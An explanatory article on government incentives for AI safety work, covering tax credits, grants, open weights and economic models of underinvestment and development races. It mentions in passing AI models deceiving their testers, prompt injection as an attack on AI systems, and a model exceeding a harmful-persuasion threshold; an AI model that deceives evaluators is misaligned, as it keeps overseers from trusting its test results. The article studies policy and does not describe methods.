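# Public incentives for AI safety: tax relief, open-source support and innovation policy

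## What are public incentives for AI safety?

Public incentives for AI safety are benefits that governments offer to companies, researchers or customers for voluntary steps that make harm from AI systems less likely. In March 2025, for example, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked the US Congress for a 25% tax credit on AI security research (*AI Security Tax Incentive*, 2025). Most of the tools come from general research policy, which now relies mainly on tax relief to support business research. According to the OECD's *Government support for business R&D approaches record highs* (2026), tax incentives make up 60% of government support for business research in the organisation's 38 mostly rich member countries, up from 28% in 2004.

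The policy-studies book *Carrots, Sticks, and Sermons* sorts government tools into economic means (carrots), regulation (sticks) and information (sermons), and a public incentive is a carrot. A mandate requires a firm to do something, such as test a model before releasing it, and a fine penalizes a firm that disobeys. A firm that turns down an incentive is no worse off than before. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, sums up mandates and penalties as "do this or else" and argues for rewards, partly because anything else currently has little political support in Washington.

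A firm isn't paid for keeping a voluntary pledge and usually owes nothing for breaking it. In 2023, OpenAI said it would give a new safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Within a year the company had disbanded the team, and Arbel puts the share the team received at 1% to 2%. OpenAI lost no public benefit, because none depended on the promise.

In practice, incentives and penalties overlap. A government can attach conditions to a benefit and take it back when a firm breaks them, which tax lawyers call recapture. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose this in *Racing to Safety* (2026) for developers that turn out to be unsafe. For a firm that has budgeted around the relief, the threat of losing it works much like the threat of a fine. Refusing the relief can also put a firm at some disadvantage once a competitor has accepted it. One typology in Department of Justice Canada's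 *There Ought to Be a Law!* accounts for this overlap by placing policy tools on a sliding scale of coercion, and a heavily conditional tax credit would sit some way along it.

The definition excludes money that a government spends on its own laboratories and staff, because that money doesn't directly reward anyone else for changing what they do. It therefore excludes the funding for the federal AI standards centre in a bill that a House committee advanced in June 2026, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

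### Safety spending and security spending

Safety spending is money meant to reduce harm from an AI system. It pays for testing, for safeguards and for alignment research, which tries to make systems act as people intend. Security spending is money meant to protect systems, data and model weights from attack or theft. (The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.)

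Researchers disagree about whether AI safety includes deliberate misuse. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent, so safety deals with accidents and security deals with adversaries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts malicious misuse under safety as well. The wider definition is more useful for incentives. A filter that stops a chatbot from helping someone build a weapon is meant to reduce harm from the system, so it would be odd for a safety subsidy to exclude it because the user had bad intentions.

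Encrypting a company's payroll records is only security work, while checking whether a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice to honest patients is only safety work. Defending an AI system against prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the system will read, is both, because the attack is a breach and what the system does next may hurt its user.

A proposal's name is a poor guide to the kind of spending it would support. The "AI security" credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation covers eight research areas, including protection against attack, alignment, bias and human-AI collaboration.

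### What the tax tools are worth

A tax credit directly reduces the tax a firm owes. A deduction reduces its taxable income, so it saves the firm the amount deducted times the tax rate. The Tax Policy Center's *What are tax credits and how do they differ from tax deductions?* explains this for personal taxes, and the same arithmetic applies to companies. The US corporate tax rate is 21% under FindLaw's copy of *26 U.S.C. § 11*.

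A profitable firm that spends $100 on safety research can deduct the $100 as an ordinary business cost, which saves $21 at a 21% tax rate with no special incentive. An extra 25% deduction lets it deduct $125 instead, which saves another $5.25 (21% of $25). A 25% credit saves the full $25.

*OBBBA The Research Credit and Section 174* (Holtzman and Casimir, 2026) states that US firms claiming the existing research credit must either reduce their research deduction or accept a smaller credit. If a safety credit followed the same rule, and the firm reduced its deduction by the amount of the $25 credit, it would lose $5.25 in ordinary tax savings and gain $19.75 overall.

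| Treatment of $100 of research | Total tax saved | Net cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deduction only | $21.00 | $79.00 |
| Extra 25% deduction | $26.25 | $73.75 |
| 25% credit, deduction cut by the amount of the credit | $40.75 | $59.25 |
| 25% credit, full deduction kept | $46.00 | $54.00 |

A 25% incentive can be worth $25, $19.75 or $5.25 on the same $100 of research. At a 21% tax rate, an extra deduction would have to be about 119% of the spending to match a full 25% credit (25 divided by 0.21).

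A tax exemption leaves some income untaxed, so its value depends on the tax rate as well as the amount exempted. Proposals can confuse exemptions with tax credits, which directly reduce the tax owed. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel illustrates the 25% proposal with a hypothetical developer that earns a $10 million credit on $40 million of research. He then describes the $10 million as exempt income, which would save the developer only $2.1 million at a 21% tax rate.

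Exemptions usually apply to the income that research produces, while credits and deductions apply to the spending on it. The OECD's *Tax incentives for research and development* compares them by the pre-tax return a research project needs to break even. Across 55 jurisdictions, relief on spending lowers that return by an average of 2.9 percentage points and relief on income by 0.4, though the OECD cautions that the two models are not directly comparable. The gap probably matters more for safety than for most research, because much safety work, such as discovering that an AI model can deceive its testers, earns no income to exempt.

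Faster write-off changes only the timing of a deduction. If a firm must deduct $100 of research spending in equal parts over five years, it saves $4.20 in tax each year; if it can deduct everything at once, it saves the whole $21 now. At an interest rate of 5%, with the first instalment taken immediately, the earlier saving is worth about $1.90 more. *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) proposed write-off rules that favour safety research over capability research. The United States now has little room to do this, because a law of July 2025 restored immediate write-off for all domestic research (US National Science Foundation, *Section 174 updates*). The tax code could favour safety on timing mainly by slowing the write-off for other research.

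An ordinary tax credit gives a developer running at a loss nothing this year, because the firm owes no tax. A refundable credit pays the firm in cash whatever it cannot use. Many countries instead let firms carry unused relief forward, which is worth less because firms receive it later and only if they make a profit. The OECD estimates that a large profitable firm in a typical member country can expect a subsidy of 16% on an extra unit of research spending, compared with 13% for a large loss-making firm.

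### Grants, prizes, purchases and legal protection

A grant is money for a chosen project, usually paid before anyone knows whether it will work. A prize goes to whoever achieves a stated result, so the competitors carry the risk of failure. A purchase commitment is a government promise to buy a product if it meets a specification, which gives firms a reason to develop something that has no market yet.

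Exclusivity is a legal right to sell a product or use an invention without competition for a limited time. It costs the treasury little directly, but customers pay for it through higher prices. A safe harbour protects those who meet a stated standard, or stay within stated limits, from some legal claims or duties. It also appears to cost the government nothing, but people harmed by the protected conduct may bear the loss.

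Arbel proposes AI versions of several of these: a tax credit for customers who subscribe to certified AI services, priority in federal purchasing for firms with good safety records, patents on safety methods that owners must license at modest royalties, and a presidential medal. The table lists such proposals alongside existing incentives. "General" in the last column means the tool is open to research or inventions of any kind, including AI safety, but gives safety no special treatment.

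| Tool | Who gets the benefit | What triggers it | Who bears the cost | Status for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research tax credit | Firm that owes tax | Qualifying spending | Taxpayers | General credits exist; safety credit proposed |
| Refundable credit | Firm, even at a loss | Qualifying spending | Taxpayers | General in some countries; proposed as an option for safety |
| Extra deduction | Firm with taxable income | Qualifying spending | Taxpayers | General in some countries; safety version proposed |
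| Income exemption | Firm with profitable inventions | Income from them | Taxpayers | General in some countries |
| Faster write-off | Firm with taxable income | Qualifying spending | Taxpayers | General in the US; safety version proposed |
| Customer credit | Buyer of a certified service | Purchase | Taxpayers | Proposed |
| Grant | Company, university or charity | Successful application | Taxpayers | Exists, for example from the UK AI Security Institute |
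| Prize or award | Winner | Stated result | Sponsor | Used for AI cyber defence in the US; safety medal proposed |
| Purchase commitment | Supplier | Product that meets the specification | Taxpayers, as buyers | Safety preference in federal purchasing proposed |
| Exclusivity | Inventor or seller | Patent or approval | Customers and competitors | General patents exist; special licensing for safety proposed |
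| Safe harbour or legal exemption | Developer | Meeting the standard or staying within the limits | Possibly people harmed | Exists in part: the EU's AI Act lifts some duties from open-source models |

The US research credit has headline rates of 20% or 14%, depending on the method a company chooses, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) describes research as the most favoured type of investment in the federal tax code. A safety credit would therefore add to a system that already subsidises research, including research that makes models more capable. Its effect on a developer's choices would depend on how much more tax relief safety work received than other work.

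### Open software and open weights

Some of these benefits go to software and models that developers give away. Open-source software is code that anyone may read, use, change and share, and AI companies build on a great deal of it. An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer has published the code and data behind it. In the glossary of Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report*, a model is open-source only if its essential components are public, under terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose. According to the glossary, people still disagree about which components are essential. A law that grants relief to "open source" AI therefore has to specify which components must be public, and a model with downloadable weights but secret training data may or may not qualify.

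### From money to reduced harm

The economic case for subsidising AI safety rests on externalities, which are harms or benefits of a firm's actions that fall on others and don't appear in its accounts. If a developer publishes a method for detecting deception in models, its competitors and their customers benefit without paying. If it releases a dangerous model, strangers bear part of the damage. A subsidy is meant to give the developer a financial reason to take into account some of the benefit to others.

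The subsidy's effect depends on its additionality, the part of the subsidised activity that would not have happened otherwise. Suppose a laboratory would have spent $80 on safety research without a 25% credit and spends $100 with it. If the credit covers all its spending, the government gives up $25 and gets $20 of extra research. Evaluators have to estimate the $80 because they cannot observe it. A rise in safety budgets after a credit begins would prove little by itself, since budgets could have risen anyway as the industry grew. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that revenue from the most advanced models grew by over 400% in a year.

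Any incentive must complete four steps: money is offered, the money changes what the recipient does (additionality), the resulting safety work is done well, and that work reduces harm. An incentive can fail at any step. A non-refundable tax credit may never reach a developer that makes losses. A firm may take the money and report existing work under a new name. The work may be new but poor, or aimed at the wrong target. Arbel notes that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general capability, so a laboratory could show progress on "safety" just by building a more capable model.

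Safety research reduces harm only when someone uses it. The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda from more than 100 contributors, says existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Bengio and colleagues judge the science on child sexual abuse material and "nudification" comparatively mature. They see the main constraints as standardisation, adoption and building safeguards that users cannot remove. A research tax credit would do little for adoption in this area, but a purchasing rule or a safe harbour tied to using the known methods might do more.

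Most evaluations of research incentives measure only whether firms spent more on research or hired more researchers, because tax records and business surveys provide that data. This is reasonable when the government's goal was more research. For AI safety, though, research is only a means to an end, and there is little evidence about its later effects. Bengio and colleagues reviewed measures to help society withstand and recover from AI-related harm and found that many are at an early stage or lack systematic evaluation.

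## Why might AI developers spend too little on safety?

In the economic sense, a developer spends too little on safety if one more dollar would prevent more than a dollar of expected harm. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, including harm to people who have no dealings with the developer. A company that spends billions can therefore still spend too little, while a small share of a company's budget can be enough if no further safety measures are worth buying.

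### What developers spend now

The best available figure is Anthropic's estimate, reported in Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, that safety took about 6% of its research compute (computing power used for research rather than for serving customers) in one week of 2026. Anthropic normally plans its computing power as one pool rather than job by job, so the estimate relies on best-effort labels for that week. It excludes salaries and depends on how work that makes a model both safer and more useful was classified.

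Anthropic uses only part of its compute for research. Gan estimates from the company's stock-market filing that paying customers accounted for no more than 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. If the labelled week was typical, safety work used less than 6% of all Anthropic's compute.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel estimate a larger imbalance, with AI laboratories investing "tens to hundreds of times more" in making systems powerful than in making them safe. Anthropic's 6% would be a ratio of about 16 to 1, even if all its other research compute went to capability. A ratio of 100 to 1 would mean a safety share below 1%. Some companies may well be at that level, but Gan notes that laboratories don't yet keep the accounts needed to audit safety compute. The claim is a rough estimate until someone traces it to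 spending records, and the upper end has less support than the lower.

Percentages can also mislead when the total is growing. OpenAI's 20% pledge applied only to the compute it had secured by 2023, and the company spread it over four years. Haykel describes it as 20% of the company's compute budget, a much larger promise. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, OpenAI's computing capacity roughly tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. A fixed block equal to 20% of the 2023 total would have shrunk to under 7% of capacity after one year and about 2% after two. Jan Leike, a leader of the safety team promised the compute, wrote when he resigned that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sums are now much larger. OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so each percentage point for safety would cost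 $500 million.

Another approach is to count publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) uses a language model to sort the titles of each company's research output into safety, capabilities and other. The companies are hard to compare because Google DeepMind's entries come from an index of papers, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's come from posts on their websites. Titles also don't show what the work cost, and a company may be more willing to publish its safety research than its capability research.

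Voluntary agreements haven't settled how much developers should spend on safety either. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models, but according to Gan, the accord sets aside no compute for safety research. In 2024, Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

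A low share of spending on safety doesn't prove that developers spend too little. They spend too little only if something leads them to stop when more spending would still be worthwhile. Economists offer three reasons this might happen: much of the harm falls on outsiders, one firm's protection depends on what other firms do, and competitors can copy safety methods without paying for them.

### Harm that falls on outsiders

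A company that bears only part of a loss has less reason to prevent it. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) models how much a firm should spend to protect information from attack. With one change, the model also gives the size of the subsidy needed to make the firm take account of losses to others.

In the model, L is the money the firm would lose in a breach, multiplied by the probability that someone attacks. The vulnerability v is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra. If it spends z, that probability falls to S(z,v), and each further dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The firm's expected saving is [v − S(z,v)] × L. It should keep spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss:

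−S_z(z,v) × L = 1

Here S_z is the change in the breach probability for each extra dollar, which is negative because spending makes a breach less likely.

Suppose S = v/(az + 1), with v = 0.5 and a equal to one per million dollars. Suppose also that an attack is certain and a breach would cost the firm $10 million, so L is $10 million. Working in millions, the condition becomes 0.5 × 10/(z + 1)² = 1. So (z + 1)² = 5, and the firm spends about $1.24 million.

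If an attack also causes $30 million of loss to outsiders, such as customers whose records the attacker sells, the firm's own calculation doesn't change. But the best amount for everyone together depends on the total loss of $40 million instead of the firm's $10 million, so (z + 1)² = 20 and spending should be about $3.47 million.

With a subsidy at rate s, the firm pays only 1 − s of each dollar spent on safety, so it stops spending when the last dollar saves it 1 − s dollars. To get the firm to spend $3.47 million, the government has to pay 75% of the cost, which equals the outsiders' share of the loss (30/40). Whatever the shape of S, the right subsidy rate in this model is the share of the loss that falls on others, if money is the only thing limiting the firm's safety spending.

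| Subsidy rate | Firm's spending | Chance of breach | Expected loss to firm | Expected loss to outsiders | Cost to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.24m | 22.4% | $2.24m | $6.71m | $0 |
| 25% | $1.58m | 19.4% | $1.94m | $5.81m | $0.40m |
| 75% | $3.47m | 11.2% | $1.12m | $3.35m | $2.60m |

A 25% subsidy, the rate that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed for AI security research, raises spending only to about $1.58 million, which closes about 15% of the gap. But it lowers total costs (spending plus all expected losses) from $10.18 million to $9.33 million, which is 38% of the improvement that the 75% rate would bring, because the first extra dollars reduce expected losses the most.

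The same 25% subsidy can also have no effect. If the firm's own loss were $1 million and outsiders stood to lose $39 million, the best level of spending would still be $3.47 million. Without a subsidy, the firm would spend nothing, because even its first dollar would save it only 50 cents. With the subsidy, that dollar would cost it 75 cents, so it would still spend nothing. Raising its spending to $3.47 million would take a subsidy of 97.5%. Modest credits are therefore likely to have the least effect where a developer bears the smallest share of the harm.

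Gordon and Loeb are best known for proving that, for two broad classes of breach function, a firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without any extra security. (The function above belongs to one of those classes and has a lower ceiling, 25%.) Mathematicians later extended the result to many other functions, as *Investing in Cybersecurity* recounts, but it doesn't hold for every function. If the only protection available removes the whole risk for slightly less than the expected loss, the firm should spend nearly 100% of that loss to buy it. The ceiling is also based only on the firm's own losses. In the example above, the best amount for everyone is 69% of the firm's own expected loss of $5 million, but only 17% of the $20 million that everyone together expects to lose.

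The Gordon-Loeb model is a poor guide to the worst AI risks. It excludes catastrophic losses, and nobody knows how much spending on a safeguard would reduce the chance of losing control of an advanced system. A firm also cannot lose more than it owns. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) judged that the largest technology companies could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion, while many AI start-ups plausibly could not. He didn't think this was the industry's main problem, because he doubted that the heads of leading start-ups would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash.

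A shortage of compute may also be holding developers back. Anthropic reports in its filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded the company's capacity, and Gan points out that extra compute for safety has to come from either customers or capability research. Suppose an hour on a chip costs a developer $3 and would earn $5 from a customer. A 25% credit for using that hour on safety is worth 75 cents, far less than the $5 in lost revenue.

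### Protection that depends on other firms

A firm can also have less reason to protect itself when other firms are careless. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) begins with the example of airlines that transfer bags to one another. Each airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a bomb can still arrive in a bag from an airline that doesn't screen.

In their two-firm example, a disaster costs a firm 1,000. A firm that doesn't invest in protection has a 20% chance of causing its own disaster and exposes the other firm to a 10% chance of one. Protection costs 185 and removes both risks, but it doesn't reduce the danger from the other firm. The table gives each firm's expected cost.

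| | Firm B invests | Firm B does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A invests** | A: 185, B: 185 | A: 285, B: 200 |
| **Firm A does not invest** | A: 200, B: 285 | A: 280, B: 280 |

If firm B invests in protection, firm A pays 185 if it also invests and 200 if it doesn't, so A invests. If B doesn't invest, A pays 285 if it invests and 280 if it doesn't, so A doesn't invest either. Both outcomes are stable, and the two firms can be stuck in the one where neither invests, even though each would save 95 if both did.

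B's carelessness makes protection less valuable to A because the disaster can happen only once. Protection saves A an expected 200 if B is safe, but only 180 if B is careless, because there is then a 10% chance that A suffers the disaster whatever it does.

A very small subsidy can solve this problem. A subsidy above 5, less than 3% of the cost of protection, makes investing the better choice whatever the other firm does. If protection cost 250, neither firm would invest, even though each would save 30 if both did. Only a subsidy of more than 70 (28% of the cost) would then guarantee that both invest. The subsidy needed therefore depends on whether each firm would invest if it were sure the other would, or would refuse even then.

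The incentive can shrink further as the number of firms grows. On a computer network, one infected machine can infect all the others. With the same probabilities and ten firms on a network, a firm whose nine neighbours are all unprotected would pay at most about 77 for protection, and that amount falls towards zero as the network grows. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, extend the analysis to firms that differ from one another and find that one firm's decision to invest can sometimes lead all the others to invest. In such cases, a government would do better to pay the one firm that endangers the rest than to offer everyone a small credit.

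These papers deal with airlines and computer networks, and they apply only loosely to AI. Shared reputation is probably the closest parallel. Trout argues that an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation, and a careful developer can't prevent a competitor's accident. Theft of model weights is similar in some ways. If criminals can steal a powerful model from the least secure developer and remove its safeguards, the safeguards on everyone else's models prevent less misuse. Nobody has measured the probabilities for AI, so the papers' model can't be used to calculate a subsidy rate.

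### Safety methods that competitors copy

A firm may do less safety research because other firms are working on it. Heal and Kunreuther note that a firm has less reason to work on a problem if another firm is likely to solve it first, unless being first brings some advantage, such as a patent. Firms can keep little of the gain from safety research they publish, which economists call low appropriability.

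Suppose a method for detecting deception in models costs $10 million to develop and would save each of five developers $4 million. The industry would save $20 million, but a developer that pays for the work alone and publishes it would lose $6 million. Keeping the method secret would save that developer no more than $4 million and leave the other four without it. Trout lists such spillovers to other developers, along with the large up-front cost of research, among his reasons for expecting too little safety work.

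Making developers pay for all the harm they cause outsiders would give each developer a stronger reason to use a safety method, but each could still wait for someone else to invent it. A research subsidy directly lowers the cost of inventing one.

### Model providers and their customers

A company that sells access to its model can recover part of the value of safety work through its prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in their chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses money or reputation and the provider does not. Both can pay for extra safety training. The provider's training makes the model safer for every agency, while an agency's training helps only that agency.

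The provider chooses its safety spending first and then negotiates a fee with each business separately. It can charge more for a safer model, but the businesses keep part of the extra value. They might all gain by jointly paying the provider to spend more on safety, but they can't do so through separate negotiations. The provider may therefore spend less than would maximise the industry's total profit.

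The businesses tend to spend more than that level. An agency that has fewer accidents has lower costs, which helps it take sales from its competitors. Part of its gain is their loss, so the industry as a whole gains less than the agency does. The spending is "too much" only in the narrow sense of industry profit, which leaves out harm to the public. Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds the benefit consumers get from the products, but it also leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers.

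The best target for a subsidy depends on who already does the safety training. If the businesses do some of their own, subsidising them raises the total amount. A modest subsidy to the provider would then mostly shift training to the provider, because the businesses would cut back as the provider did more. It can still raise industry profit, because it makes up for the joint payment that the businesses cannot arrange. If the businesses do no safety training, the subsidy should go to the provider.

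Tsoy's model covers only everyday failures that more training data can reduce, and excludes catastrophic risk. This matters because the incentives in the model all come from costs that the businesses bear themselves, while most of the loss in a catastrophe would probably fall on people who are neither providers nor customers.

### Do customers, reputation and insurers already reward safety?

There is a good case that markets already pay for much of the work on AI safety. Trout argues that safety is hard to separate from product quality. Chatbots sometimes invent company policies, and unreliable models sell poorly for high-stakes uses such as core banking, so a developer that solved the problem would win customers. He expects strong competition to produce considerable spending on preventing frequent accidents that harm paying customers. A subsidy for that kind of work would mostly fund what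 developers would do anyway. Developers also make some sacrifices for safety without being paid to. According to Gan, Anthropic's filing describes delaying releases and limiting early access so that safety measures can keep pace with capabilities.

The argument is much weaker for rare disasters. A developer that prevents one has nothing to show its customers, and the benefits may come long after the current race for market share. Trout cites a growing number of reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Haykel describes one case in which OpenAI reportedly hurried its evaluation of GPT-4o in 2024, and an internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's own standard for harmful persuasion. A few such cases don't show how common the problem is, but they suggest that the risk of losing a good reputation didn't stop these companies from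 rushing their tests.

Insurers could in principle push developers to spend more on safety. An insurer that has to pay for accidents can charge careless developers more, inspect their work or refuse to cover them. But insurance can also make a developer less careful, since someone else now pays for its mistakes. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concludes that insurers can help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than customers. Ordinary policies typically exclude these risks, however, and he thinks a specialised insurer for the major developers is unlikely to appear unless governments require those developers to buy cover.

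## Can a subsidy make a race between AI developers more dangerous?

A subsidy can make a race between AI developers more dangerous if it speeds up their work more than it improves safety. The 75% subsidy worked out earlier was for a firm that decided only how much to spend on protection. Developers in a race also decide how hard to compete, and cheaper research affects both decisions. Economists use game theory to study the two together, writing down each developer's costs and rewards and looking for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no developer would want to change on its own.

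### A model of safety and performance

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, describe developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. More performance gives a developer a better chance of winning the race, and more safety makes a disaster less likely. If X_p is the compute a firm spends on performance and X_s the compute it spends on safety, then

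p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is the system's performance, B is the firm's skill at producing it, and β is how quickly performance grows with compute. A and α are the equivalents for safety. The last term is the safety-performance tradeoff. A more capable system is harder to keep safe when θ is positive and easier when θ is negative.

Safety, s, is the odds that the firm doesn't cause a disaster. If s is 9, the odds are 9 to 1, so the probability that it doesn't cause one is 9/10.

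A firm's chance of winning, q, is its share of all the firms' performance added together, so a firm with twice the performance of its only competitor wins two times in three. In the base case any firm can cause a disaster, including one that loses the race, and σ is the probability that nobody does. A firm's expected payoff is

u = σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (X_s + X_p)

The prize is worth 1, d is what a disaster costs the firm, and r is the price of compute. The formula leaves out harm to the public, so the externality described earlier remains, and the race adds a further problem.

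### Cheaper compute for everyone

A general compute subsidy lowers r for all firms. To see what happens to safety, put the first equation into the second:

s = (A / B^θ) × X_s^α × X_p^(−θβ)

If a firm multiplies both kinds of compute by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, doubling both kinds of compute multiplies safety by about 0.84 when θ is 1.5 and by about 1.19 when θ is 0.5. Safety stays the same when θ = α/β. When identical firms compete, cheaper compute lowers safety if θ is above that value and raises it if θ is below.

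A lower price may also change the ratio of safety compute to performance compute, but the dividing line stays at θ = α/β. In an equilibrium between identical firms, this ratio depends on how safe the firms are, and price affects it only through safety. When θ = α/β, a price cut makes firms buy more of both in the same proportion, and safety doesn't change.

In this example, two identical firms each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, which would cost each of them half the value of the prize. The table shows the equilibrium before and after the price of compute halves, with α and β still at 0.5.

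| θ | Chance of disaster before | Chance of disaster after | Safety's share of compute before | Safety's share of compute after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 19.0% | 17.1% | 33% | 30% |
| 1.0 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 40% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 19.0% | 20.1% | 50% | 54% |

When θ is 1.5, both firms use a larger share of their compute for safety as it gets cheaper, but a disaster still becomes more likely. When θ is 0.5, the share used for safety falls, and so does the risk. The share of compute a developer uses for safety, such as Anthropic's 6%, could therefore be a misleading measure of whether a general subsidy has worked. The effects here are fairly small, at one or two percentage points for a 50% price cut.

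There is little evidence on the real value of θ. Jensen and colleagues cite work from 2021 and 2022 in which scores on some safety benchmarks improved with compute. But, as Arbel pointed out, many safety scores rise with general capability, so a rising score could make θ look low even if the risk of disaster had not fallen.

### Subsidies for one developer

A government could instead give cheap compute to a single firm. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy can push the chance of disaster as close to zero as the government likes, provided the firms lose something in a disaster. The subsidised firm gets so far ahead that others practically can't compete. It can then stop worrying about performance and use its cheap compute for safety.

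A small subsidy to the same firm can instead make the race more dangerous, because the firm still has to compete and spends part of the subsidy on performance. The large-subsidy result also assumes a fixed prize. If a better model earned the firm more even without competitors, the firm would still have a reason to improve performance.

Most realistic subsidies would be too small to end a race, so it matters who gets them. Suppose one of two competing firms is better at turning compute into performance, and the government can halve the price for either of them. If θ is low, both firms are willing to spend on safety. It is then better to help the weaker firm, because helping the stronger one would widen its lead and push the weaker one to cut corners. If θ is high, both firms are reluctant to spend on safety. It is then better to help the stronger firm, because a wider lead takes some pressure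 off it. In one of the paper's examples with a very high θ, the best policy is to subsidise nobody.

These results are for the base case, in which a losing firm can still cause a disaster. If only the winner can cause one, subsidising the stronger firm is better whenever θ is above −1, which includes every case in which capability makes safety harder.

In this model, whether a government should subsidise the more careful developer depends on what "careful" means. Jensen and colleagues find that if the careful firm is the one that thinks safety is expensive to achieve, subsidising it is better than subsidising its competitor when their beliefs differ enough and only the winner can cause a disaster. When one firm is only somewhat more worried than the other, subsidising it can easily be the worse choice.

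If one firm is more careful because it expects to lose more in a disaster, subsidizing the less careful firm is better under many of the values tested. A subsidy to the careful firm makes its reckless competitor cut corners to keep up, and the careful firm may not be able to offset the added risk. If the reckless firm gets the subsidy instead, its lead relieves some of the pressure on it, and the careful firm won't give up much safety to catch up. *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, a blog post on the same model, gets this result even when the careful firm is also better at producing safety.

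The post suggests that the result comes from assuming that developers who lose the race can still cause disasters. In an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, only the most capable developer can cause one, and a firm that knows it can't lead drops out. In the newer model, a firm always benefits from buying at least a little performance, so one that falls behind takes more risk instead of leaving. Real developers are probably somewhere between the two models. A company in third place can still release a dangerous model, but it may also run out of investors.

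### Paying for safety instead of compute

The subsidies so far let firms spend the help however they like. A follow-up to the paper, *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, compares three ways of attaching the money to safety:

- a subsidy for safety research only
- a subsidy on all of a firm's spending if an auditor certifies that the firm will reach a set level of safety
- a penalty for firms that fail to reach that level

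Only a summary of this work is public. According to the summary, all three are roughly better for safety than a general compute subsidy, and the last two can cost much less and produce much more safety than the first.

The example with θ at 1.5 helps explain why a safety-only subsidy is weaker. If the government halves the price of safety compute only, the chance of disaster falls from 19.0% to 16.8%, whereas it rises to 20.1% when all compute gets cheaper. But the safety-only subsidy also leads each firm to buy 22% more performance compute, because a safer firm risks less by adding performance. If the firms had bought the same extra safety compute without adding performance, the chance of disaster would have fallen to 14.7%, so the faster race cancels almost half of the possible reduction.

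A firm can't do this as easily when payment depends on the level of safety it finally reaches. If higher performance makes its system less safe, it has to do more safety work or lose the money. The certificate also has to account for how the firm will behave once it has the subsidy. Paying a developer because it has a good record, by contrast, leaves it free to become less careful afterwards.

A penalty also depends on the final level of safety, but it pays nothing to firms that pass. According to the summary, developers might even welcome one. If each would work more safely as long as the others did too, a penalty large enough to make them all do so could leave them all better off.

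Both policies need an auditor who can tell how safe a system will be before anyone uses it, and the comparison assumes that such an auditor exists.

### Rewards and punishments between developers

Other models use evolutionary game theory, in which firms copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating their best choice. Researchers then work out which behaviour spreads. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses this method to compare rewards with punishments.

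In the model, two teams race over many rounds to win a large prize. A safe team pays a small cost each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team pays nothing and moves faster, but with some probability a disaster wipes out everything it has gained. The table shows a team's average winnings per round when the unsafe speed is 1.5 and the disaster risk is 50%. The unit is the prize divided by the number of rounds a safe team needs to win it. The table leaves out the small per-round costs and income.

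| | Other team is safe | Other team is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Team is safe** | 0.50 | 0 |
| **Team is unsafe** | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones, 0.50 against 0.375. But whatever the other team does, each team gains by being unsafe.

This conflict exists only for a middle range of risk. When the prize is large and unsafe teams move v times as fast as safe ones, two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones if the disaster risk is above 1 − 1/v. But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3v), where it earns more than unsafe behaviour against an even mix of safe and unsafe teams. If v is 1.5, the conflict exists at risks between 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, teams learn to be safe without any incentive.

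In the model, unsafe development is better for everyone at risk levels below 0.33, because the extra speed is worth more than the risk. This result assumes that a disaster destroys only the winnings of the team that caused it, which doesn't fit AI very well. If a disaster also hurt outsiders, safe development would be better for society at lower levels of risk, and the conflict zone would start below 0.33.

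Han and colleagues then add safe teams that respond to what their competitors do. A punishing team slows down an unsafe competitor, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. A rewarding team speeds up a safe competitor by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action also somewhat slows the team that takes it.

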